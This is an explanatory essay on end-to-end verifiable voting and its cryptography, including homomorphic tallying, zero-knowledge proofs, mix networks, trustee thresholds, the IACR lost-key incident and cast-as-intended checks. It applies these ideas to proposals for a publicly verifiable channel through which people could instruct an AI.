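# End-to-end verifiable voting and risk-limiting audits as models for auditable instructions to an AI

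## Elections that produce evidence, and the proposal to instruct an AI the same way

End-to-end verifiable voting is a family of election methods that let voters check their own ballots and let anyone check the count, without trusting the software or the officials. In a risk-limiting audit, auditors draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported outcome until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. Both methods address the difficulty of showing that every vote was counted correctly without revealing how anyone voted.

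A bank customer who doubts a balance can read the statement line by line and, if a deposit is missing, produce the receipt. A voter cannot do this, because an election must not hand out receipts that show how people voted. The modern secret ballot dates from 1856, when the Australian colonies made all ballot papers identical. Before that, parties could print their own papers, whose style and size revealed how someone voted (Keeler and Smyth, 2026, *Secrecy and Verifiability*). Ballot secrecy is stricter than ordinary confidentiality. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) states that voters must be unable to prove how they voted even if they want to, since a voter with proof can sell the vote or suffer for it.

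*End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2015) describes the problems with the obvious ways to let voters check an election. If officials publish every voter's name and vote, everyone can check the result, but nobody has any privacy. If they publish pseudonyms instead of names, a dishonest authority can give one pseudonym to two people who are likely to vote alike. Both will find "their" vote on the list, and the authority can fill the spare line as it likes. If officials publish each voter's real name beside an encrypted vote, the votes are secret again, but voters can't read them and need some other way to know that the entries are right and that the total follows from them.

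### One vote, from the voter's mind to the total

When a voter selects candidate B on a screen, a device turns her choice into an encrypted ballot and sends it to a server, which stores it. After the polls close, officials compute and announce the total. Someone could alter her vote at several points in this process.

The device itself could display B and encrypt A. Ballots are *cast as intended* if the ballot the device produces contains the choice the voter made. This is awkward to check, because only the voter knows what she chose and she cannot do encryption in her head. Müller and Truderung (2023), in *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second Device*, cite Swiss and Estonian rules that entitle voters to such a check.

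A ballot could disappear or be replaced between the device and the official record. *Recorded as cast* means that the official record contains the ballot the device sent. This is easier for the voter to check, because she only has to find her exact encrypted ballot on a public list. Since the encrypted ballot doesn't reveal her vote, she can also ask a party or a newspaper to do this for her.

*Tallied as recorded* means that the announced total follows correctly from the ballots in the official record. Anyone can check this, and one competent checker may be enough. Benaloh and colleagues note that a single verifier who finds an error can overturn a result if the evidence is specific enough for others to confirm.

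All of these properties can hold in a stolen election. If somebody adds ten thousand ballots in the names of people who stayed at home, every real voter still finds her ballot and the sum is still correct. Detecting this fraud requires *eligibility verifiability*, which means that anyone can check that every counted ballot came from a different entitled voter. *Proverum* (2020) calls this property crucial for any voting system, on paper or not. But it conflicts with secrecy. A coercer may order someone not to vote at all, and the full defence against that is to hide who voted. Bernhard and colleagues describe this defence as difficult, though not impossible, to reconcile with a public check of eligibility.

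The vocabulary varies between authors ("collected" often replaces "recorded", and some merge the last two stages). *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) draws a more important distinction, based on who can do the checking. Any single observer can verify some properties for the whole election, typically the count and the eligibility of voters, while each voter can verify others only for her own ballot, typically that it was cast as intended. Checks of the second kind depend on enough voters doing them. Bernhard and colleagues insist that a verifiable election is not verified until people run the checks, report failures, and get a response from the authorities.

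### Software independence

Software handles the vote at most of the points where it could change. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) gave the field its test for this risk. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software can still have faults, as long as any that change the winner leave a trace.

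Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, tests for software independence by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any software in the system. The system fails if that adversary could rig the election without fear of detection. A touchscreen machine that keeps only electronic records fails, because the adversary's software produces those records. A system in which voters mark paper ballots by hand and a scanner counts them passes, because a hand count of the paper would expose a rigged scanner. Rivest's less obvious case is the electronic poll book, the list of who has turned up to vote. If it keeps no paper record, nobody can audit whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters, so that part of the system fails even if the scanners are sound.

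Even good testing can miss faults in voting software. Rivest and Wack mention a machine that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that held only 3,000. In that election, 4,400 votes were lost and officials had to rerun part of it. They doubt that trial runs on election day would have caught the fault. Certification can also miss errors, because confirming that a machine runs the approved version does not show whether that version is correct. Rivest's maxim is to "verify the election results, not the voting system".

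If officials can only detect an error, they may know that the result is wrong without knowing who won. *Strong* software independence also requires that they can correct a detected error without holding a new vote. Whether a voting machine meets this standard can depend on the legal status of its paper printout. If the law accepts the printout as the ballot of record, officials recount the paper. If the printout can be used only to reveal errors, they have to hold a new vote.

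### Evidence that the losers can accept

Software independence is a property of equipment. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark and Wagner (2012) argued that the election as a whole should provide convincing affirmative evidence that the reported outcome reflects how people voted. An election must both reach the correct outcome and show that it is correct. They combine software-independent systems and risk-limiting audits with compliance audits, which check whether the paper trail is complete and whether anyone could have tampered with it. Bernhard and colleagues stress that the losers are the people who most need convincing.

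The record is poor by that standard. About three quarters of American voters in 2016 used systems that produced a paper record they could inspect. But Bernhard and colleagues found that no state had adequate rules for preserving the paper, and none required enough checking of it by hand to confirm the electronic results.

Appel and Stark (2020), in an article also titled *Evidence-Based Elections*, go further and argue that software independence is too weak. Their example is the ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints a completed paper ballot for the voter to inspect. In an experiment with real voters, only 7% noticed when the device was programmed to misprint one of their votes. If hackers made such devices alter 5% of the votes in a contest, 7% of that 5%, or about one voter in 285, would complain. No sensible official would void an election on their word, because they could not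 prove that they weren't mistaken or lying. The other 4.65% of votes would stay altered, enough to flip a fairly close race. The system would still pass Rivest and Wack's test, because some voters would have detected the fault.

Two stricter terms are therefore needed. A voting system is *contestable* if, whenever a software fault has changed the outcome, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is *defensible* if, whenever the reported outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence of that, whatever the software did. Appel and Stark hold that hand-marked paper ballots meet both conditions when officials look after them properly, and that machine-marked ballots meet neither. Their argument seems right, and it matters well beyond voting machines, because someone who discovers fraud can do little about it without evidence they can show to a stranger.

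### The cryptographic vocabulary

Verifiable systems that do without paper need some other object to show to strangers, and a handful of cryptographic tools supply it.

*Public-key encryption* uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can read it. Keeler and Smyth work through a toy case of ElGamal encryption, a common choice in voting. The public numbers are 23, 5 and 8. The private key is 6, and 8 is the remainder when $5^6$ is divided by 23. To vote for candidate 2, the device picks a random number, say 3, and computes

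$$5^3 \bmod 23 = 10, \qquad 5^2 \cdot 8^3 \bmod 23 = 12.$$

The encrypted ballot is the pair (10, 12). Had the random number been 5, the ballot for the same candidate would have been (20, 9). Without this randomness, a snoop could encrypt each candidate's number and see which result matched. The holder of the private key removes the randomness and recovers $5^2$, hence candidate 2. In practice the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to compute the private key from the public one. Officials can also split the private key among several *trustees* so that, for instance, any three of five must cooperate to decrypt anything.

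A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data of any size. Finding two different inputs with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible, so two people can check that their copies of an archive match by comparing one line of characters.

A *commitment* lets someone publish data that conceals a value, then later reveal that value and no other. One way to make a commitment is to publish the hash of the value joined to a long random string, then later reveal the value and the string. In some voting designs, the ballot paper carries encrypted candidate codes, and Bernhard and colleagues point out that printing the ballot also commits the system to the encryption before the voter marks it.

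A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the standard example, which Keeler and Smyth use, you have a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, chooses whether to switch them, and shows them again. You then say whether they were switched. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be below one in a million. Your friend ends up convinced that the balls differ but still cannot tell which one is red. Election officials use such proofs to show that they added up encrypted ballots correctly, without decrypting any individual ballot.

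All of these objects go onto a *bulletin board*, a public record of encrypted ballots and proofs. Keeler and Smyth require that anyone can read the board, nobody can remove or change an entry, everyone sees the same contents, and the board stays available throughout. Ensuring that everyone sees the same contents is the difficult part. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes how a log's operator, or a thief with the operator's keys, can show different readers different histories that each look valid. It proposes having thousands of independent witnesses sign every new entry. The designers of *vVote* (2014), a system for elections in the Australian state of Victoria, proposed the simpler remedy of publishing a hash of the board by newspaper or radio. Security proofs, however, typically assume an honest board. *A Peered Bulletin Board for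 Robust Use in Verifiable Voting Systems* (2014) quotes the view that "we don't know how to build a secure bulletin board", and reports that no implementation was generally available at the time.

### The proposal

The investor Jaan Tallinn (2017) told a conference on AI safety that the field needed a way to figure out what humanity wants, because audiences kept asking him whose values an aligned AI would follow. One common answer is that the public should decide. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), for example, calls for moving control over a model's shared rules from a small group of developers to a representative public. Experiments along these lines exist, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds little sign that AI companies have meaningfully adopted them.

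If an advanced AI is to act on humanity's collective choice, that choice has to reach it through an *instruction channel*, the whole path from people's choices to the instruction the AI receives. An AI that follows instructions faithfully will follow a forged one just as faithfully, so whoever controls the channel controls the AI, and the more obedient the AI, the more complete that control. The proposal is therefore that members of the public who trust neither the channel's operators nor its software should be able to check it, as they can check a verifiable election.

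This is an inference from voting, and the AI literature supports parts of it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, compares tampering with an AI that follows society's aggregate values to hacking voting machines, where an intruder might add, remove or change votes, or change the tabulation. These attacks correspond closely to the properties above. Eligibility verifiability would expose added votes, recorded as cast would expose removed ones, the two checks on the individual ballot would expose changed ones, and tallied as recorded would expose a false tabulation. The closest match to the remedy is *Beyond AGI Control*, an undated forum post from a small project called BeTrueCore, which proposes that people express a collective will continuously, anonymously and with cryptographic proof. The post is a sketch, and it overstates what zero-knowledge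 proofs can do when it credits them with eliminating insincere preferences, because a proof can show that a ballot is valid but not that the voter was sincere.

A practical objection is that a channel open to all of humanity would presumably run over the internet, and Appel and Stark state flatly that no currently known technology can secure internet voting. In *The Future of Voting*, Dzieduszycka-Suinat, Murray and colleagues (2015) were more hopeful, but they still advised against any online public election until officials had wide experience of end-to-end verifiable voting in person, and they left open whether anyone could build a system that met all their requirements. The objection concerns speed and convenience more than the principle, because people could instruct an AI on paper at polling places once a year if they were content to instruct it that rarely.

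When the channel carries votes among fixed options, the ballots determine the correct result, and anyone can recompute it or check a proof of it. If a million people instead write down what they want, a person or program has to summarise the texts, and no calculation can settle whether the summary is faithful. Cryptography could still show that a particular program ran on exactly those texts, but people would have to judge whether it summarised them fairly.

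Yet there are reasons to want more than a vote count. The Collective Intelligence Project's whitepaper dismisses national voting as yielding "crude approximations of collective values" that are ill-suited to steering technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes two schools of public input, one that aggregates preferences numerically and one that relies on deliberation. Only the first produces the kind of tally that voting cryptography was built to protect. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the furthest from a vote count. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains it as having a superintelligence do what people would want if they knew what it knows and could think as fast. Nobody casts a ballot in that scheme, so there is no record against which to check the AI's conclusion.

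Even a plain count does not protect against bias in how the ballot presents the question. Rivest noted that a screen might show one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. He placed this outside software independence because there is no correct outcome to protect until the voter has chosen. The same reasoning excludes loaded wording, which Baum lists among the ways to bias an AI's picture of what society values. Baum also argues that deciding by vote who may vote and how votes are combined would be circular, since those choices determine the vote's result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats collective control as a matter of who takes part, which decisions are open to them, and how their input turns into influence. Verifying the channel mainly addresses how input turns into influence.

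## Proving that encrypted ballots were added up correctly

Election officials can't read encrypted ballots one by one without destroying secrecy, so they have to work out the total from the encryptions and then convince strangers that it is right. Cryptographers have solved this part of verifiable voting, called *tallied as recorded*, more completely than any other, and a patient reader can do most of the arithmetic by hand.

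### Adding votes without opening them

In this example referendum, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The public numbers are a prime, $p = 23$, and a base, $g = 4$. All multiplication is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The powers of 4 cycle through eleven values (4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, 9, 13, 6, 1). This means that 4 has "order 11", and exponents matter only modulo 11. The secret key is 3, and the public key is $4^3 = 64$, which is 18 modulo 23.

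To encrypt a vote $v$, the voter's device picks a random number $r$ and publishes the pair $(4^r,\ 4^v \cdot 18^r)$. Cryptographers call this *exponential* ElGamal, because the vote sits in the exponent. Three voters produce these ballots:

| Vote | Random number | Encrypted ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (16, 8) |
| 0 | 5 | (12, 3) |
| 1 | 1 | (4, 3) |

Anyone can now multiply the first halves together, and likewise the second halves:

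$$16 \cdot 12 \cdot 4 = 768 \equiv 9, \qquad 8 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 = 72 \equiv 3 \pmod{23}.$$

Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the result, (9, 3), equals $(4^8,\ 4^2 \cdot 18^8)$, which is what a device would produce by encrypting the number 2 with the random number 8. Encryption that allows this kind of calculation is called *homomorphic*.

To decrypt the sum, the key holder raises the first half to the power of the secret key, $9^3 = 729 \equiv 16$, and divides the second half by the result. Dividing by 16 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 13, because $16 \cdot 13 = 208$ leaves a remainder of 1. This gives $3 \cdot 13 = 39 \equiv 16 = 4^2$, so the total is 2. The key holder used the secret key once, on the sum, without decrypting any individual ballot.

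Getting from 16 back to the exponent 2 means computing a discrete logarithm, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for large numbers in general. It is easy here because the total can't exceed the number of voters, so a computer can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matches.

Using 4 as the base matters because the toy numbers that Keeler and Smyth use, with 5 as the base, would leak the vote. With their key, the second half of a ballot is always a square modulo 23 for candidate 2 and never a square for candidate 1, so anyone could sort the ballots without the private key. Every power of 4 is a square, so that test doesn't work when the base is 4. Real systems also choose their base carefully. ElectionGuard, an open-source toolkit for verifiable elections, uses a 4,096-bit prime (more than 1,200 digits) and a base whose order is a 256-bit prime, according to its *Baseline Parameters*.

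With more candidates, a ballot becomes a row of encrypted zeros and ones, and officials add up each column separately. Keeler and Smyth's example uses only two columns for three candidates, since subtracting the first two totals from the number of ballots gives the third.

### Dishonest voters and dishonest officials

Nothing so far stops a voter from encrypting a 5. If the second voter encrypted 5 with the same random number, her ballot would be (12, 13), which looks like any other, and the total would be 7. Seven votes from three voters would reveal the cheating, but five extra votes among three million would not. She could also encrypt 10, which is the same as −1 modulo 11, so her ballot would cancel somebody else's yes and bring the total to a plausible 1.

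Officials can cheat more easily by announcing the wrong number. Only they have the secret key, so nobody else can decrypt (9, 3) and contradict them.

Both kinds of cheating call for a zero-knowledge proof, and the one for decryption is simpler. The officials publish 16, the number they divided by, and prove that one and the same secret exponent takes 4 to 18 and takes 9 to 16. In NTUA's *Helios*, a set of lecture slides from the National Technical University of Athens, this condition appears as an equality between two discrete logarithms. The proof takes four steps:

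1. The official picks a random number, say 7, and publishes $4^7 \equiv 8$ and $9^7 \equiv 4$.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge, say 2.
3. The official answers with the random number plus the challenge times the secret key: $7 + 2 \cdot 3 = 13$, which is 2 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that $4^2 \equiv 8 \cdot 18^2$ and that $9^2 \equiv 4 \cdot 16^2$. Both sides of the first equation come to 16, and both sides of the second to 12.

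Suppose the official wants to announce a total of 3. He would have to claim that he divided by 4 instead of 16, but no single exponent turns 4 into 18 and also turns 9 into 4. Whatever he publishes in step 1, at most one of the eleven possible challenges has an answer that passes the check. His false claim therefore has at most a 1 in 11 chance of passing here, and at most about a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance with numbers of the size ElectionGuard uses.

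The verifier learns nothing about the key, because anyone could write such an exchange without knowing the key. They would pick the challenge and the answer first, then calculate the pair for step 1 that makes the equations work. The exchange therefore convinces the verifier only if the prover sent the pair before seeing the challenge.

The proof for ballots uses the same trick of working backwards. The ballot (16, 8) holds a 0 if a single exponent takes 4 to 16 and 18 to 8. It holds a 1 if a single exponent takes 4 to 16 and 18 to $8/4 = 2$. The second statement is true, and the voter's device has the exponent, 2, so it can prove that statement honestly and fake the proof of the first by working backwards. The verifier sends one challenge, which the device may split into two parts, one for each proof, as long as they add up to the original. The device chose the fake proof's part in advance,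 which fixes the part for the real proof, and it can answer the real proof's part only because the second statement is true. Both proofs pass and the verifier can't tell which is genuine, so the verifier learns that the ballot holds 0 or 1 but not which.

A ballot with several options needs one more proof, because otherwise a voter could encrypt a 1 for every option. Multiplying the encryptions on a single ballot gives an encryption of the number of options chosen, and ElectionGuard uses that product to show that the voter stayed within the limit.

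### A hash in place of the verifier

A live exchange convinces only the person who sent the challenge. Bystanders may suspect that the two parties agreed on the challenge beforehand, and a voter's phone can't answer challenges from everyone who might want to audit the election ten years later.

The standard solution is the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*. The prover computes the challenge by hashing the numbers from step 1. Since nobody can predict a good hash function's output, the prover can't tailor those numbers to the challenge. The proof becomes a file that anyone can check at any time. However, a forger can now retry in private as often as he likes. With eleven possible challenges, he would succeed after about eleven tries, so a secure scheme needs an astronomical number of possible challenges.

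*How Not to Prove Yourself*, a 2012 paper by Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, distinguishes a strong version of this method, which hashes both the step 1 numbers and the statement to be proved, from a weak version, which leaves the statement out. In the weak version, a cheater can obtain the challenge first and then choose a false statement to fit it.

Helios, the best-known web-based verifiable voting system, used the weak version. Keeler and Smyth sketch how someone who sets up a Helios election could exploit this. The attacker starts the proof for a ballot before the ballot or the key exists, obtains the challenge, and then calculates a private key that fits it. The resulting ballot contains many votes instead of one but passes every check.

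Belenios, a French system built on the Helios code, avoided that mistake but had a different one. *How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again* describes a flaw that would have let an attacker who controlled both the voting server and the trustees fake a proof. A verifiable count is supposed to withstand such an attacker. Researchers found faulty proofs in Switzerland's system too.

The official verification program accepts a forged proof because it runs the faulty check as designed, so thousands of people could run it and all be fooled. Anyone can run the program, but only a few specialists can tell whether its check is the right one, so "anyone can check the count" is true only in a limited sense.

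### Shuffling instead of adding

Adding encrypted ballots works only when the result is a sum of the votes. In an instant-runoff election, voters rank the candidates and officials eliminate the weakest one in each round. A ballot's effect depends on who is still in the race, so column totals aren't enough to count the later rounds. Write-in votes also can't be added this way because they don't fit into columns.

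For such elections, officials can use a *mix network*, an idea David Chaum published in 1981. It imitates shaking a ballot box. Each server in a series takes the whole list of encrypted ballots, changes how each one looks, and passes the list on in a new random order. The trustees then decrypt the ballots one by one and count them by the election's rule.

With ElGamal, a server can change a ballot's appearance without knowing the vote by multiplying the ballot by an encryption of 0. Encrypting 0 with the random number 4 gives (3, 4), and multiplying the ballot (16, 8) by this gives (2, 9), which still encrypts a 1. An observer who sees (16, 8) go in and (2, 9) come out among thousands of others can't connect them. The link between voter and vote stays hidden as long as at least one server keeps its shuffle secret.

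A dishonest server could swap real ballots for its own, so each server publishes a zero-knowledge proof that its output contains the same votes as its input. Earlier designs used a cruder check. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) describes how auditors in Votegrity, Chaum's 2004 system, use randomised partial checking, which requires each server to reveal where a random selection of its ballots went. This check will almost certainly expose a server that changes many ballots, but a server that changes only one has a fair chance of going undetected.

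Keeler and Smyth say that adding encrypted ballots cannot handle ranked-choice or approval voting. This seems too strict for approval voting, because an approval ballot is a row of zeros and ones with no limit on the number of ones. Version 2.0 of ElectionGuard added proofs that an encrypted number lies within a given range, which extends addition to methods where voters give scores or points, including the Borda count. Some organisations shuffle encrypted ballots when they could add them. GEANT, which links European research networks, ran a committee election in December 2025 on Zeus, a version of Helios with a mix network. GEANT's *eduGAIN Steering Committee Elections* (2025) records 61 votes from 159 voters, who could each pick up to three names, and addition could have handled these ballots.

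Shuffling reveals more than adding because every individual vote becomes public, though without a name. This is harmless when there are three possible votes. With twenty candidates to rank, there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so a vote buyer can tell each seller to rank the candidates with no chance of winning in a particular order, then look for that order among the published ballots. The problem would be worse if people instructed an AI in their own words. Their texts could not be added together, and a mix network would publish every text, so anybody could compare them with people's known writing.

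### Helios, Belenios and ElectionGuard

Helios runs in a web browser and normally adds votes instead of shuffling them. Voters had cast more than 2 million votes with it when *Is your vote truly secret?* (2023) was published, mostly in universities and professional societies. It has other known flaws besides the weak hash. In a race with three candidates, a Helios ballot contains two encryptions, each with its own proof. An attacker can copy Alice's ballot, swap the two encryptions along with their proofs, and submit the result as his own valid ballot. If Alice voted for candidate 1, the attacker's ballot is a vote for candidate 2, and in a small election the totals may then reveal her vote. Keeler and Smyth report that a release planned to fix the weaknesses never appeared, and that researchers have since proved that a revised design, Helios'16, keeps votes secret and is verifiable.

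Helios also has no public check that ballots come from real voters, so a dishonest server could add fake ones. Belenios closes this gap by giving each voter a credential that her device uses to sign the ballot, and nobody can forge the signature without it. In both systems, the published data can show who took part. Organisers have used Belenios in hundreds of elections, and it went through a certification campaign in France in 2024. Neither system protects voters from coercion at home. For example, the voter who cast (16, 8) can prove that she voted yes by revealing her random number, 2, because anyone can then redo the encryption and compare.

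ElectionGuard is a toolkit that other manufacturers can build into their voting machines, so officials can add it to an ordinary polling place and keep the paper ballots. Its designers tried to make independent checking easy. Verification software needs only modular addition, multiplication, exponentiation and a standard hash function, according to slides by Benaloh (2024), one of the designers. ElectionGuard has had modest use in public elections: Fulton, Wisconsin (2020), Preston, Idaho (2022) and College Park, Maryland (2023), plus an audit in Inyo County, California. Utah absentee voters and the Paris suburb of Neuilly-sur-Seine used it remotely in 2023. None of these three systems has yet been used for a whole national election, where the incentive to attack would be far greater.

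### How many trustees should it take?

Whoever can decrypt the sum can also decrypt a single ballot without leaving a trace. The proofs can't detect this because they only verify the total. Verifiable systems therefore divide the secret key among trustees, ideally people who distrust one another.

The simplest arrangement requires all the trustees to take part in decryption. Suppose three trustees choose the secret numbers 5, 2 and 7, which add up to 14, or 3 modulo 11. Each publishes 4 raised to their number, which gives 12, 16 and 8. The product of these is 18, the public key from the referendum, and no trustee has known the secret key 3. To decrypt the sum (9, 3), each trustee raises 9 to their secret number, which gives 8, 12 and 4. The product is 16, the same number a single key holder would have found.

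A *threshold* scheme lets a smaller group of trustees decrypt. If any two of three should be enough, the trustees' shares are points on a straight line whose height at zero is the secret key. On the line $3 + 2x$, the key is 3 and the shares at 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 7 and 9. Any two points fix the line and therefore the key, while a single point is compatible with every possible key. In practice the trustees combine their partial decryptions and never reconstruct the key. The trustees with shares 5 and 7 compute $9^5 \equiv 8$ and $9^7 \equiv 4$, and $8^2/4$ again gives 16. ElectionGuard calls its trustees guardians and lets officials choose how many must cooperate, according to its *Structure and Processes*.

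The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, used Helios for its 2025 election of three directors and four officers. Members voted from 17 October to 16 November, according to Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Decryption required key shares from all three trustees. Two supplied theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key, so the result could not be decrypted. IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", declared the election void, and began a new one on 21 November with the same candidates. Yung resigned as trustee, and the association announced a written procedure for handling keys and a new rule that two of the three trustees would be enough for decryption.

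Nobody had tampered with the election. The encrypted ballots were intact, and anyone could see on the election's public page which share was missing. The association could verify everything else about the election, but nobody could read the result. Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem* reports that Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the *New York Times* that managing secret keys is the hardest part. Public elections run the same risk, as a failure involving keys in Basel showed.

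The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could read the votes, but under the new rule any two can. If $t$ of $n$ trustees must cooperate, the votes stay secret with up to $t - 1$ corrupt trustees and can still be counted with up to $n - t$ lost keys. These two limits add up to $n - 1$, so for a given number of trustees, raising one lowers the other.

| Rule | Corrupt trustees that secrecy survives | Lost keys that the count survives |
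|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |

If each trustee had an independent 1% chance of losing a key, the old rule would void about 3% of elections and the new one about 0.03%. The association could have kept its old level of secrecy and still survived one lost key by adding a fourth trustee and requiring any three of the four keys. That looks like the better choice if it could find a fourth person.

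Erring on the side of secrecy is defensible, since officials can repeat a vote but can't make people forget what they have read. This argument is stronger for a learned society than for a country, where a second election may have a different winner. Requiring every trustee's key for decryption also gives each trustee a veto. Nothing suggests that the loss in 2025 was deliberate, but outsiders can't tell a lost key from a withheld one, and trustees from rival parties would sometimes have a motive to withhold theirs. The motive could be even stronger in a channel for instructing an AI. If the AI kept following its last valid instruction until a new one arrived, a trustee who liked the old instruction could keep it in force by claiming to have lost a key. Such a channel would need to keep working when several trustees are missing, and it would need a predetermined rule for what the AI does when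 no result arrives.

### What a verifier takes on trust

Someone who runs every check on a copy of the bulletin board can confirm that the announced total is the sum of the votes in the valid ballots on that copy. They don't have to trust the server, the trustees or any official software, but they do rely on a sound design, a correct verification program and a computer that runs it faithfully. The checks cover only the ballots on the board, not whether those ballots match what voters chose. If a voter presses yes and her device encrypts a 0, the ballot and its proof are still valid.

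The secrecy of the ballots depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and a large quantum computer could compute them. The correctness of the count depends mainly on the hash function. A pair such as (16, 8) can hold only one vote, whatever anyone's computing power, so a person who learned to compute discrete logarithms could read every ballot on an old board but could not make those ballots add up to a different total. Such assumptions can fail without much public warning. US agencies said in December 2026 that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography, but Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the agencies did not say which.

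The remaining assumption is that everyone sees the same board. Suppose the server shows the third voter in the referendum all three ballots but shows everybody else only the first two. Those two ballots multiply to (8, 1), which decrypts to a total of 1, and the trustees can prove that total correct. The third voter finds her ballot on the board and the auditors find a valid proof, but her vote isn't counted. She would notice if she ran the whole verification on her own copy, because a total of 1 doesn't match three ballots that contain two yes votes, but most voters will only look for their own ballot. A hash published by newspaper or radio, as the designers of vVote proposed, protects them only if they compare it with the hash of the copy they were shown.

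Designers still tend to assume that this problem won't arise. *MultiBallot* (2026), a proposal for collecting signatures online in Switzerland, assumes that both the board and the talliers are honest overall, and calls this "not a particularly strong assumption" because several parties can share each role. The assumption is reasonable if the parties are rivals who would gladly expose one another, but much less so if one government appoints them all.

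## Checking that the device recorded what the voter chose

Suppose the third voter in the referendum presses yes and her device encrypts a 0. With the same random number as before, it sends (4, 18) instead of (4, 3). The proof that the ballot holds 0 or 1 is valid, and she finds (4, 18) on the bulletin board exactly as her device sent it. The three ballots now multiply to (9, 18), which decrypts to a total of 1, and the officials can prove that they decrypted it correctly. If an intruder altered enough votes in this way, the referendum would have the wrong result and the officials' proof would still be valid.

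The voter can't redo the encryption by hand, and if a second computer does it for her, she has to trust that computer. Designers have found four main ways around this problem.

### Making the device open a ballot

The Benaloh challenge tests the device on ballots that nobody will count. Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, sets out the steps for a polling place:

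1. The voter makes her choices on a screen. The device encrypts them and prints the encrypted ballot, or a hash of it, on a receipt that she can't see yet.
2. The device asks whether she wants to cast this ballot.
3. If she answers yes, the device adds a digital signature and releases the receipt. She takes the encrypted ballot to a poll worker on a card, and can look for it on the bulletin board later.
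4. If she answers no, the device prints the choices it encrypted and the random number it used. She discards this ballot and starts again.

By step 2 the device has already printed the encrypted ballot, and it can't predict whether the voter will cast the ballot or open it. Suppose it encrypted a 0 for a voter who pressed yes, and printed (16, 2). The first half, 16, fits only the random number 2, and with that number a yes vote would be (16, 8). If the voter opens the ballot, the device must either reveal the 0 or print numbers that anyone can show to be wrong. The voter has to discard an opened ballot because its random number would prove how she voted.

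The receipt stays hidden until the voter decides whether to cast the ballot or have it opened, because a coercer could otherwise use the receipt to dictate that decision. He might tell her to vote for A, to cast the ballot if the printed code is odd, and to have it opened if the code is even. If she secretly votes for B and gets an even code, opening the ballot would reveal that she disobeyed. Benaloh calculates that such a rule can expose a disobedient voter at least a quarter of the time, which is probably enough to make most people comply.

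The challenge works only if the device can't predict which voters will challenge it. Benaloh therefore keeps voters' identities away from the device, and he warns that even the cards could leak information if a poll worker kept one kind for people who look unlikely to check. Somebody also has to issue challenges, though it needn't be the voters. Adida (2007), in the blog post *Responding to Ronald*, suggested that party representatives and civil liberties groups mix with the voters and test the machines throughout election day. They can do this because nobody has to identify themselves until they cast a ballot. Such groups can't fill this role when people vote at home. Helios offers a version of the challenge on the voter's own computer, but a party's tests on its own laptops can't show whether the voter's computer is infected.

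### Return codes and second devices

Return codes let a voter check the ballot she actually casts. Before the election, officials mail her a sheet with a different short code beside each candidate. She votes on her computer, which sends the encrypted ballot to a group of servers. Together, the servers calculate the code for her encrypted choice without decrypting it, then send the code back for her to compare with the sheet. If malware encrypted A when she chose B, the servers return A's code. To avoid detection, the malware would have to display B's code, but it has no access to the sheet and would have to guess. With four-digit codes, a guess succeeds about once in 10,000 tries.

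This protection depends on keeping the codes on the sheet secret from the attacker. A dishonest printer could pass them to whoever wrote the malware, and so could the servers if enough of them colluded. The voter also has to know to expect a code, since malware could leave out the screen that shows it.

Switzerland uses return codes. *Voter Perception of Cast-as-Intended Verifiability in the Estonian I-Vote Protocol* (Hilt, Sein and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier comparison which found that return codes require fewer assumptions about voters' behaviour than the Benaloh challenge or a second device. In a user study, return codes were also the best of the three at exposing manipulation, followed by the Benaloh challenge. However, participants in that study had to report suspected manipulation through the system they suspected, which was a flaw in its design.

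A second device, usually a phone, can do the arithmetic that the voter can't. The computer passes the random number to the phone, typically as a QR code on the screen. The phone fetches the encrypted ballot from the server and encrypts each possible vote with that random number until one matches. In the referendum, with the random number 2, it would calculate (16, 2) for no and (16, 8) for yes. If the server holds (16, 8), the phone displays yes. Estonian voters have been able to check their votes this way since 2013.

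The method assumes that no attacker controls both devices. This is plausible when they run software from different suppliers, but less so when the same company wrote both programs or the voter's phone and laptop share an account. The phone also has access to her vote, so she now has to trust two devices to keep it secret.

### Invisible ink in Takoma Park

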